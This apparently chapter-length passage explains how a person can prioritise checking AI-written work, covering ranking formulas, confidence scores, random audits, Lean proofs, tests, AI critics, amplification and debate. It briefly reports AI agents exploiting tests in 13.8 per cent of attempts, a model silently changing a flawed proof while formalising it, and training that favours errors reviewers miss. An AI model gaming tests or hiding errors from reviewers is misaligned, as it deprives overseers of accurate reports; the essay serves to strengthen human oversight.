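Some ordinary documents have a little of the same redundancy. In a budget with totals for every row and column, one wrong entry throws off two totals, so a reader who checks a few sums is more likely to notice it. But this only catches slips, because an assistant that invents a figure will usually calculate the totals from it, and every sum will then be correct.

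## Which parts should the person check first?

A person who can check only a few dozen of the day's 800 claims will usually prevent more harm by choosing them than by drawing them at random. A simple rule scores each claim by how much harm a minute of checking would prevent on average:

value per minute = probability of error × detection rate × cost of the error / minutes to check

If a check is equally likely to expose an error in any claim, the detection rate doesn't affect the order of checking. Suppose the bus report's headline figure, the money the town would save over twelve years, has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, would do 100 units of damage if it were, and takes five minutes to check. Its score is 0.02 × 100 / 5 = 0.4. A date in the background section has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, would do one unit of damage and takes one minute to check, so its score is 0.1. The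 person should check the headline figure first, although the date is five times as likely to be wrong.

The rule adapts an old result about searching. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes someone looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each box has a probability of holding the object, a search time, and a detection rate, which is the chance that a search finds the object if it is there. The searcher finds it soonest, on average, by always opening the box with the highest probability × detection rate / time. The object is worth the same wherever it is found, but some errors in a report matter more than others, so the rule for claims also multiplies by how serious the error would be.

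A claim's score falls after each check that finds no error, so the scores can be used to decide when to check a claim twice. If checks catch nine errors in ten, the headline figure scores 0.36 on the first check and 0.036 on the second, so the person should check the date (0.09) in between. If checks catch only half of all errors, a second check of the headline figure scores 0.1 and the date scores 0.05, so the person should check the headline figure again before turning to the date. This assumes that the second check is independent of the first, which probably requires a different source or a different person.

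Anything that makes a check quicker also raises its score. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates staff reviewing US food-assistance cases, some of which carry AI warnings about a specific problem. In the simulation, staff who checked all the warnings first, starting with the riskiest cases, generally left fewer payment errors uncorrected in the same working time than staff who took every case in order of risk.

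### Guessing how likely an error is

The person has to guess most of these numbers, and the probability of error is the easiest to get badly wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time a bad guess wastes in a model where finding a fault takes five minutes on average. Someone who thinks the assistant errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes, so it is better to guess high when unsure.

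Lijo also tested how underestimating the error rate affects an AI reviewer that could look up any of the nine figures in a short financial brief. In the test, 30 per cent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the correct rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong one. The reviewer was a single model with the cost of checks and mistakes written into its instructions, so the result is weak evidence about how people would behave.

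A reader can often tell which claims are more likely to be wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, most of which were irrelevant to any given question. The models were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time when an answer took two linked look-ups, and 38 to 71 per cent of the time when it took five. The five-step figures come from only seven questions, and an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how it graded the answers, but the drop is large.

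A purchase price copied from one brochure is therefore unlikely to be wrong. The twelve-year saving combines that price with an electricity tariff, a mileage estimate and the terms of a grant, so 2 per cent is probably too low an estimate of its chance of error. At 20 per cent, the saving would score 4.

### Working back from the conclusion

The harm from a false claim depends mostly on whether the conclusion, or the decision based on it, needs that claim to be true. To find these claims, the person can start at the recommendation and ask what has to be true for it to be right. If the recommendation is that the town replace its diesel buses, the new ones must cover the routes in winter, cost less over their lifetime and charge overnight. The person then asks the same question about each condition until they reach claims they can look up.

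It helps to ask how wrong each claim would have to be to change the answer. Suppose the buses can travel 300 km on a charge and the longest daily route is 220 km. If they lose 20 per cent of their range in winter, they can still travel 240 km, but if they lose 35 per cent, they can travel only 195 km. The plan fails at any loss above about 27 per cent, so it depends on the winter figure, and the person knows how accurate that figure needs to be. Even a century's error in the year the town founded its bus company would not change the answer.

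Which parts to check first also depends on how the claims combine. If the recommendation needs all three conditions, an error in any one of them invalidates the recommendation. If the report offers three separate reasons, each sufficient alone, one can be wrong without much harm, so the person can spend less time on each.

Working backwards can also expose an omission. Suppose the person has written down that the buses must charge overnight. When they look for the claim that supports this, they find that the report never mentions the depot's electricity connection.

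An assistant could do some of this work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes that AI tools extract a manuscript's main claims and link each to the exact evidence for it. That would shorten the checks, but the person should write their own list of conditions first, since an assistant that left the depot out of the report may also leave it out of a list of what matters. The paper also warns that reviewers can't verify ten loosely connected claims well, which is a reason to ask for reports that rest on a few claims.

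### Decisions that can't be undone

Two claims can be equally likely to be wrong and equally quick to check, yet deserve very different amounts of time, because an error in one would do damage for longer. An error in a trial timetable does damage until passengers complain and the town restores the old one, while an error behind the purchase of sixty buses does damage for twelve years. Sometimes it is easier to make the decision reversible than to check the claim more thoroughly. If the town first leases three buses for a winter, an error in the range figure costs it only that lease.

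The check also has to come before the step that no one can reverse. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) points out that a checkpoint after that step can only record what happened. The book recommends that systems decide which cases to send to a person by weighing factors such as their likely consequences, how reversible they are and how unfamiliar they are. Jarmak says the evidence on where to place checkpoints only indicates a direction, but the case for checking before a purchase hardly needs an experiment. If a reviewer finds the true winter range the day after the town signs the contract, it is too late to affect the decision to buy.

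### Sorting by the assistant's confidence

The assistant can help the person judge how likely each claim is to be wrong by stating how confident it is in each one. The person then starts with the claims the assistant is least confident in and works upwards until time runs out. More errors get through as the person skips more claims. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a language model got 38 of 100 answers wrong.

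| Answers skipped | Errors among the skipped answers | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 most confident | 3 | 35 |
| The 75 most confident | 22 | 16 |
| All 100 | 38 | 0 |

If the person skips the 50 answers with the highest confidence scores, three errors get through, compared with about 19 if they skip 50 at random. Skipping the next 25 lets through 19 more errors. The scores came from a statistical model that used signals such as whether repeated answers agreed, rather than the language model's own stated confidence. The statistical model was built and tested on the same 100 answers, so it may sort new ones less well.

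For deciding what to check first, it matters more that wrong claims get lower confidence numbers than that the numbers are accurate. An assistant that says "90 per cent" about every claim and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which claims to check. Overconfident numbers can still help with that choice. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give each a probability. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it did resolve.

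If an assistant understates every probability of error by a factor of ten, every score in the ranking rule falls by the same factor and the order stays the same. The only harm is that the person stops checking too early. The problem is more serious when the assistant is more overconfident about some claims than others, because that can change the order.

Sorting by confidence alone also ignores how much harm an error would do. If the person checked everything below 95 per cent confidence, they would check the date (90 per cent) and skip the headline figure (98 per cent), even though an error in the headline figure would matter more. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a rule for sending uncertain cases to people that also takes account of the possible loss, the cost of a review and the reviewer's effectiveness. The proposal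 is theoretical, and the paper does not test it.

### How much review does a confidence score save?

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tried to measure this for everyday work at financial firms. Four models each performed six tasks: copying fixed terms out of fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling account balances, classifying clients under a regulation, summarising a long filing, and comparing several filings. Each model worked in three setups and repeated every task three times, which produced 5,093 scored elements. In the first setup, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each element, and to decline when the document gave no answer. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its own output against the source.

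Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1 per cent of all elements. Ahuja set a confidence cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, just as a firm would have to apply an existing cut-off to new work.

| Setup | Share needing review | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
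| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 |

By the paper's own count, the setup with citations and confidence broke the error limit in three cases out of 20, although the paper describes self-checking as the only setup that broke it. The two setups differ by one case, which is too small a difference to show that self-checking is less safe. Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

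The figure of 100 per cent follows from the assumption that, without a confidence score, Ahuja's reviewer has no way to decide what to skip. But real reviewers know something about the tasks. Every model copied the fixed terms without error, while average accuracy on reconciling balances, which requires arithmetic, was about 80 per cent. A reviewer who knew that could skip checking most of the copied terms without confidence scores. No people took part in the study, so the figures also leave out errors that reviewers would miss in the work they inspect.

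Ahuja is a single independent researcher, and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. For someone who reviews reports, the result for summaries, which used real filings, is the more serious problem. About 96 per cent of the summaries' claims were correct, but the models' confidence was almost no help in finding the wrong ones. It scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

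### Confidence in longer documents

The summary result is worrying because there is little other evidence about long documents. *DualStake* (2026) notes that calibration has received relatively little attention in AI systems that search for evidence over many rounds before answering. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models stated better probabilities than the human tester on 200 short multiple-choice questions, but the paper warns that this may not carry over to long texts.

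According to Sánchez, the models that answered from document folders stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In an easier quiz about charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84 per cent. Models can also err in opposite directions. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether several models could name the author of a piece of writing. The Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43 per cent and was right 5 per cent of the time. A confidence cut-off that suits one assistant can therefore fail badly with another, or with the next version of the same one.

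A person who uses confidence to decide which claims to check can guard against misplaced confidence by also checking a random few of the claims they would otherwise skip. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), an auditor checks every decision below a confidence threshold and a random few above it. The threshold rises when a random check finds an error, so that more decisions get checked, and falls slightly when a check below it finds one.

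If the aim is to let at most 10 per cent of errors go unchecked, and the auditor checks a random 5 per cent of the decisions above the threshold, an error found there moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below it. This is partly because each error found in a 5 per cent sample represents about twenty actual errors.

In the long run, the share of errors that escape settles near the target, even if the confidence scores are meaningless. Poor scores only mean the auditor has to check more. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 5 per cent spot checks and 80 errors, it still allows the share to be more than 25 percentage points off target. It also assumes that the auditor is always right and that every check takes the same effort, so it can't replace the ranking rule.

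### Checking the plan before the work

A person can also review the assistant's plan before the work starts. A plan for the bus report would list the question, the options to compare and the kinds of evidence to look for, and might take two minutes to read. If the town wants cheaper public transport and the plan is to compare models of electric bus, the person can correct it before the assistant writes a 3,000-word report. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a plan addresses the wrong question, and the resulting report would waste 40 units, reading the plan scores 0.1 × 40 / 2 = 2, five times as much as checking the headline figure.

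Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures. This could mean that people review better when they see the whole task at the start than when the agent interrupts them with dozens of small requests.

The gap has other possible explanations. Most of the commands are probably routine, as Anthropic says, so 3 per cent may be close to the right rate for them. A plan contains many choices, and a user only has to dislike one to reject it. Users may also reject a plan to refine it, for example when they like the approach but want a different order. Plans may come up more often in difficult tasks or with careful users. Anthropic hasn't reported planting bad plans to see how many of them people catch, as it did with dangerous commands, so the gap doesn't show that reviewing plans finds more errors.

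The case for reading plans rests more on the arithmetic. Reading a plan can't replace checking the report, because an error like the wrong winter range doesn't appear until the assistant looks for the figure. The assistant may also depart from a plan that the person approved. Jarmak therefore recommends another human check when a task starts to grow beyond its original scope, since correcting it at the end takes much more work.

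### Six hours, minute by minute

Suppose the bus report supports a decision that the town can't reverse, four other reports support decisions that would be expensive to get wrong, and the remaining fifteen are routine. The person could divide the day like this:

| Minutes | Work | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Read all twenty plans, two minutes each, and note which decision each report will support | 0 |
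| 40–110 | Bus report: 13 minutes to read it, 7 to work back from the recommendation, 50 to check ten load-bearing claims | 10 |
| 110–140 | Check claims drawn at random from all twenty reports | 10 |
| 140–260 | Four costly reports, 30 minutes each: 13 to read, 2 to choose claims, 15 to check five | 20 |
| 260–320 | Fifteen routine reports, four minutes each: read the conclusion and check the least confident claim that affects it | 15 |
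| 320–350 | Check more claims drawn at random | 10 |
| 350–360 | Record corrections and send back reports that failed | 0 |

The person checks 65 claims, about 8 per cent of the total. If the winter range is among the ten claims the conclusion depends on and checks catch nine errors in ten, they have a 90 per cent chance of catching that error. On the detection rates assumed earlier, reading all twenty reports and checking 36 random claims would have given them a chance of about 23 per cent. This plan leaves fifteen reports almost unread, and the person should record that in the review log. They read the bus report early because attention probably falls during the day, and they split the random checks into two blocks to avoid doing them all when tired.

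The random checks take an hour that could have gone to higher-ranked claims, but they are needed because the ranking rule depends on guesses about where errors are. Without them, if the assistant is confidently wrong about a kind of claim that looks routine, those claims will score low every day and nobody will ever check them. Lidbetter's review shows how errors could collect in such places. At least in simple cases, someone hiding an object does well to favour boxes that are slow to search and where the object is easy to miss, and the searcher's best response is to vary the search order at random. This matters even if the assistant isn't trying to hide anything, because training on reviewers' approval also favours errors that reviewers don't find.

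Twenty random checks are unlikely to catch any particular error, but they can reveal a pattern. If 5 per cent of all claims are false, the twenty have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one false claim. Over a five-day week of similar work, they add up to 100 checks, enough for the rule of three to put a useful limit on the error rate, as long as the person keeps these results separate from those of the chosen checks. If a random check finds a false claim that the assistant was sure of, the person can check several more claims of the same kind, and stop skipping such claims because the assistant is confident until those further checks find no errors.

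## How much of the checking can other AI systems do?

Even with a well-planned day, the person with twenty reports checks only 65 of the 800 claims. Software could check the other 735 in minutes, but how much a pass means would depend on the kind of check. A program that verifies formal proofs can settle whether a proof is valid. A test shows that a computer program gives the right result in the cases tested. A second language model can read a report and flag possible errors, but its judgments can also be wrong.

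### Proofs that a computer can check

Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in a language called Lean, whose core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof.

A person still has to check that the formal statement and the definitions behind it express the intended claim. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula that accidentally divides by zero may be provable in Lean even though the intended claim makes no sense. The person must also make sure that the author hasn't added an axiom or used the keyword that lets Lean skip a step. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

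On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Unaided reviewers in *FactReview* averaged 95.6 minutes per review. At that rate, one person would need about 1,150 hours, or 192 six-hour days, to review all 722 manuscripts. A new proof in a specialised field usually takes much longer than 95.6 minutes to follow.

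About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and about 216 did not.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

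The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but that counts only problems found within days. Refutations tend to come before confirmations because a single bad step refutes a proof, while confirming it requires checking every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts near his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside study of 38 of the families, still lists independently compiling and checking the Lean proofs as future work. The three withdrawals are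 therefore much better established than any estimate of how many of the other 719 manuscripts are correct.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one without mentioning the change and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

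They found similar differences in a much larger proof. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. One lemma in the written paper bounds the size of a function using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

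Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof after checking its statement. But a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean checked that lemma.

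Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because doing so would require resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the translation of a typical paper goes wrong.

### Tests, and a program nobody had time to read

A person who can't prove that a program is correct can still run it and check the results. Jarred Sumner relied heavily on such tests in May 2026, when he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program he had written for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

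Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, and translating it into Rust took 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). A careful reader covering 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours to read that many lines, but 11 days have only 264 hours. The proposed change added more than a million lines, which would take at least 2,500 hours to read at that rate. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and one minute's output would take the same reader about three and a quarter hours.

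Sumner relied instead on tests containing a million assertions, each stating what some result must be. The tests were in a third language, so he could run the same ones on the old and new versions. The Rust compiler was another check, because in code that follows Rust's safety rules, it rejects several kinds of memory mistake that had crashed the old version.

He also had copies of Claude review each other's work. For every copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it wouldn't work. The reviewers saw the change but none of the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that code the compiler had accepted would release a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and then release it again.

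Sumner spent much of his own time on the process. He discussed translation rules with Claude for about three hours, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then read the workflows' output for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Changing the process can prevent the same mistake in every later file, so it can achieve far more than reading the files one at a time.

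Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy and quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on Linux. This is encouraging because Claude Code has many users, but like a flat revert rate, it reflects only the faults that people notice. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

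The translation suited this kind of checking unusually well because the old program showed what the new one should do. But the Bun team had run the same tests on every change to the old version, with a tool that detects memory errors, and still shipped the memory bugs that made Sumner want a new version.

Tests that an agent writes for its own code are weaker evidence. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of those tests showed what the program did but not what it should do, and asking for more tests made no significant difference to the outcome. In a trial at Meta, an AI tool generated test cases, of which 75 per cent built correctly, 57 per cent passed reliably and 25 per cent covered code that existing tests did not. The tool discarded the rest before engineers saw them, and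 the engineers accepted 73 per cent of its recommendations.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. Bhati cites a set of long programming tasks in which agents exploited the test in 13.8 per cent of attempts. The more a developer relies on a test, the more it matters that the agent can't edit it or guess its contents.

### Asking another model to find errors

Another language model can review work that has no formal proof or set of tests, such as a report on electric buses, by comparing it with its sources and listing what looks wrong. Researchers call a model in this role a critic.

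In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique computer code. People inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so that the model could be trained on known errors. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code, and evaluators preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, so they helped mainly by rejecting its mistaken criticisms.

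Those models are long out of date. More recent studies have tested critics on research papers, and their results seem to conflict. Son and colleagues (2025) gave models a test called SPOT, which used 83 papers containing 91 known errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of the errors, and only 6 per cent of its objections matched a known error. Later that year, Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in machine-learning papers. Experts examined 316 of its objections and upheld 263, or 83 per cent.

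The newer model probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also scored objections differently. The first would count an objection as a false alarm if it identified a real error that nobody had reported before. The second counted any real error, including trivial ones, and most were minor. The 83 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed.

The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to check one of the more spectacular manuscripts in the OpenAI release. The model's review described the result as a serious hallucination that needed a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The model may have been right, or it may have failed to follow a correct proof, and a reader who can't follow the proof has no way to tell which.

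False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose a critic flags 80 per cent of false claims and 10 per cent of true ones, and the person spends three minutes checking each flagged claim. The table shows the results for 800 claims.

| False claims in the work | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Time to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 76 | 30% | 5.4 hours |
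| 8 | 6.4 | 79.2 | 7% | 4.3 hours |

In the first case the critic is very useful. A person who recognises every error they check would find 32 of the forty by checking the 108 claims the critic flagged, compared with about five by checking 108 claims at random. In the second case the person spends more than four hours finding six errors. Over nine in ten flags are false alarms, and someone who has dismissed a dozen in a row may well dismiss the next one without looking.

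### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20 per cent of whatever got past the first, so the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4 per cent. But if the second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, the share is

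0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

or 12 per cent. With forty errors in the day's reports, one critic leaves eight. Two independent critics leave one or two, while two with correlated errors leave about five.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did larger, more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This figure is not comparable to the 60 per cent in the example, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. It is still a reason not to treat agreement between two assistants as confirmation that their answer is right.

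Agreement can look impressive for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that two graders look at 100 pieces of work. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree about the other 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90 per cent, but each passes 90 of the 100, so they would agree on

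0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 per cent even if they were marking at random. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the ten pieces that one grader fails, the other fails only five.

People and machines can also miss the same things. Anthropic's classifier easily outperformed the company's human testers, who were even less likely than usual to stop a dangerous command if the classifier had missed it.

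Giving the two checkers different evidence probably helps more than running the same check twice. A critic that reads the whole bus report may accept the 20 per cent winter loss because the surrounding text makes it seem reasonable. A critic that receives only the cited trial and is asked how much range the buses lost in winter can't be misled by the report's figure. Sumner's reviewers similarly didn't see the author's reasoning, but they were all copies of Claude, so they may still have shared some of the author's blind spots.

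A person can measure how often two AI critics miss the same errors by planting errors, as with human reviewers. Suppose a colleague plants forty errors and each critic misses eight. If their misses are independent, both critics should miss only one or two of the same errors. If they both miss five, the second critic is adding much less than its detection rate suggests.

### Splitting a question into parts

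Critics help a person judge work that already exists. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method meant to train systems on questions that are too large for a person to judge directly.

1. A person receives a difficult question, such as whether a town should replace its diesel buses, and splits it into easier ones about winter range, lifetime cost and overnight charging.
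2. Copies of the current assistant answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new assistant to give that answer directly, in imitation of the person and the old assistants working together.
5. The new assistant replaces the old one, and the person repeats the process with harder questions.

If the person asks ten smaller questions each time, the final answer in the first round draws on ten answers from the original assistant. In the second round, each of the ten answers comes from an assistant trained to do the work of a person with ten helpers, so the result draws on the equivalent of a hundred original answers. By the third round, it draws on the equivalent of a thousand, though the person still reads only ten. If everything works, nobody has to judge an answer that is too hard for them to assess, because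 they only combine parts they can understand.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The assistants learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers, which suggests that the training can work when a question divides cleanly into parts. It is harder to show that people can divide real questions that well. In 2021 OpenAI tried a related approach on whole books, with a model that summarised short sections and then summarised the summaries. People who had read a book rated the result as highly as an average human summary only about 5 per cent of the time. A theme that runs through a novel may not stand out in any one section, so the final summary can miss it.

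The method is also vulnerable to small errors. If an answer depends on a hundred parts, each right 99 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, each part would have to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time. Another option is to ask three assistants for each part and take the majority answer. If their errors were independent, this would raise the chance that all hundred parts are right from 37 to 97 per cent. If all three always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 37.

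Some wrong parts do no harm. A report can still be useful with a wrong date in it, and the person may notice when two parts contradict each other. But if an error reaches the combined answer, the new assistant learns to repeat it, and the next round builds on that. Dividing up work can also make the assistants less effective. Bhati cites a benchmark in which coding agents were about 30 per cent less successful when they shared two tasks than when one agent did both.

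The person also has to ask the right smaller questions. If nobody asks whether the depot can charge the fleet, the answers won't cover it, even if they are all correct.

### Letting two systems argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems take turns arguing for different answers in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. Developers train both systems to win, which gives each a reason to point out flaws in the other's claims. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

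In the bus example, one system recommends the purchase and the other replies that the depot's electricity connection is too weak. The first then has to show that the connection is strong enough, perhaps by producing a letter from the network operator.

Debate can also save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose a conclusion rests on two claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for ten levels, down to 1,024 basic claims. If one of these is false, an opponent who knows which one can point to the half that contains it, then the quarter, and so on, until after ten steps the judge has a single claim to check. Debate only requires one system to find the part that is wrong, while amplification has to get every part that the answer needs right.

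Experiments with human judges have been fairly encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see. Two language models that could see it argued for different answers and supported them with quotations, which software confirmed as genuine. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. The confirmed quotations probably helped, because they gave the judges evidence that didn't depend on trusting either debater.

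In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate in a harder setting, with judges assessing claims about covid-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm opinions. Judges who talked with two AI advisers on opposite sides were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate than those who talked with a single adviser. On covid-19, debate helped sceptics who had started out wrong less than it helped people who already held mainstream views. The sceptics improved by about 5 per cent, compared with up to 15 per cent for the others.

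Both experiments used short questions to which the researchers knew the answer. Long technical arguments pose a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A debater may present a hundred steps that each look 99 per cent likely, and reach a false conclusion. The opponent can be sure that something is wrong without knowing which step to attack, and any step it picks will probably look fine to the judge. A judge who rejects all long arguments will reject the sound ones too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) have proposed a form of debate meant to avoid this problem, but they support it with mathematical arguments, not tests with human judges.

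### What the person still has to decide

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody needed the theorem. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts and found only seven relevant. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, not anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions it answered. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted before the release holds that machine-made arguments still require people to understand them and take responsibility for them, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

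A town that wants cheaper public transport might receive a comparison of three electric buses from an AI assistant. An AI critic can check every figure against its source, and a debate between AI systems can correctly settle which bus is best, but the cheapest option might be to keep the diesel buses and redraw two routes. A critic could raise that possibility if someone asked it to question the framing, but only the town can say how much it values lower costs against cleaner air.

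The person also has to judge whether the checks fit the question, by asking which mistakes each one could catch. A critic that compares the winter figure with the cited trial will catch a misquotation, but it may miss that the trial took place in Spain and the town is in Norway. The person can also test the checks by planting errors in a copy of a report, such as changing an important figure or deleting an important condition. If none of the checks flags the error, there is little reason to think that other reports that pass them are free of that kind of error.

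## When does a good record justify checking less?

Suppose the person with twenty reports makes twenty random checks a day for five weeks and finds every claim correct. By the rule of three, 500 clean checks put the error rate below 0.6 per cent, and the hour they take each day starts to look wasted. The argument for spending it elsewhere goes like this:

1. The assistant did well on work that someone could check.
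2. The new work resembles that work.
3. Nothing gives the assistant reason to behave differently on the new work.
4. So the new work is probably good.

People reason this way when they stop reading a colleague's drafts, and they are often right. With an AI assistant, each of the first three steps in this reasoning needs more support than it seems to.

### What a clean record leaves out

The limit of 0.6 per cent assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, and it is higher for errors the reviewer is more likely to miss. If the reviewer catches nine in ten misquoted figures, the limit for misquotation is about 0.7 per cent. The assistant might also quote a trial correctly when the trial doesn't apply to the town. If the reviewer would notice only one in twenty of these errors, the limit for them is 3/(500 × 0.05), or 12 per cent, so the clean record is compatible with about one claim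 in eight resting on unsuitable evidence.

Another 500 checks of the same kind would halve both limits, but the second would still be 6 per cent. The person would learn more by rechecking twenty claims that passed, spending half an hour on each instead of three minutes. If two of them turn out to be wrong, the record overstated the work's accuracy.

### Judging the work or judging its source

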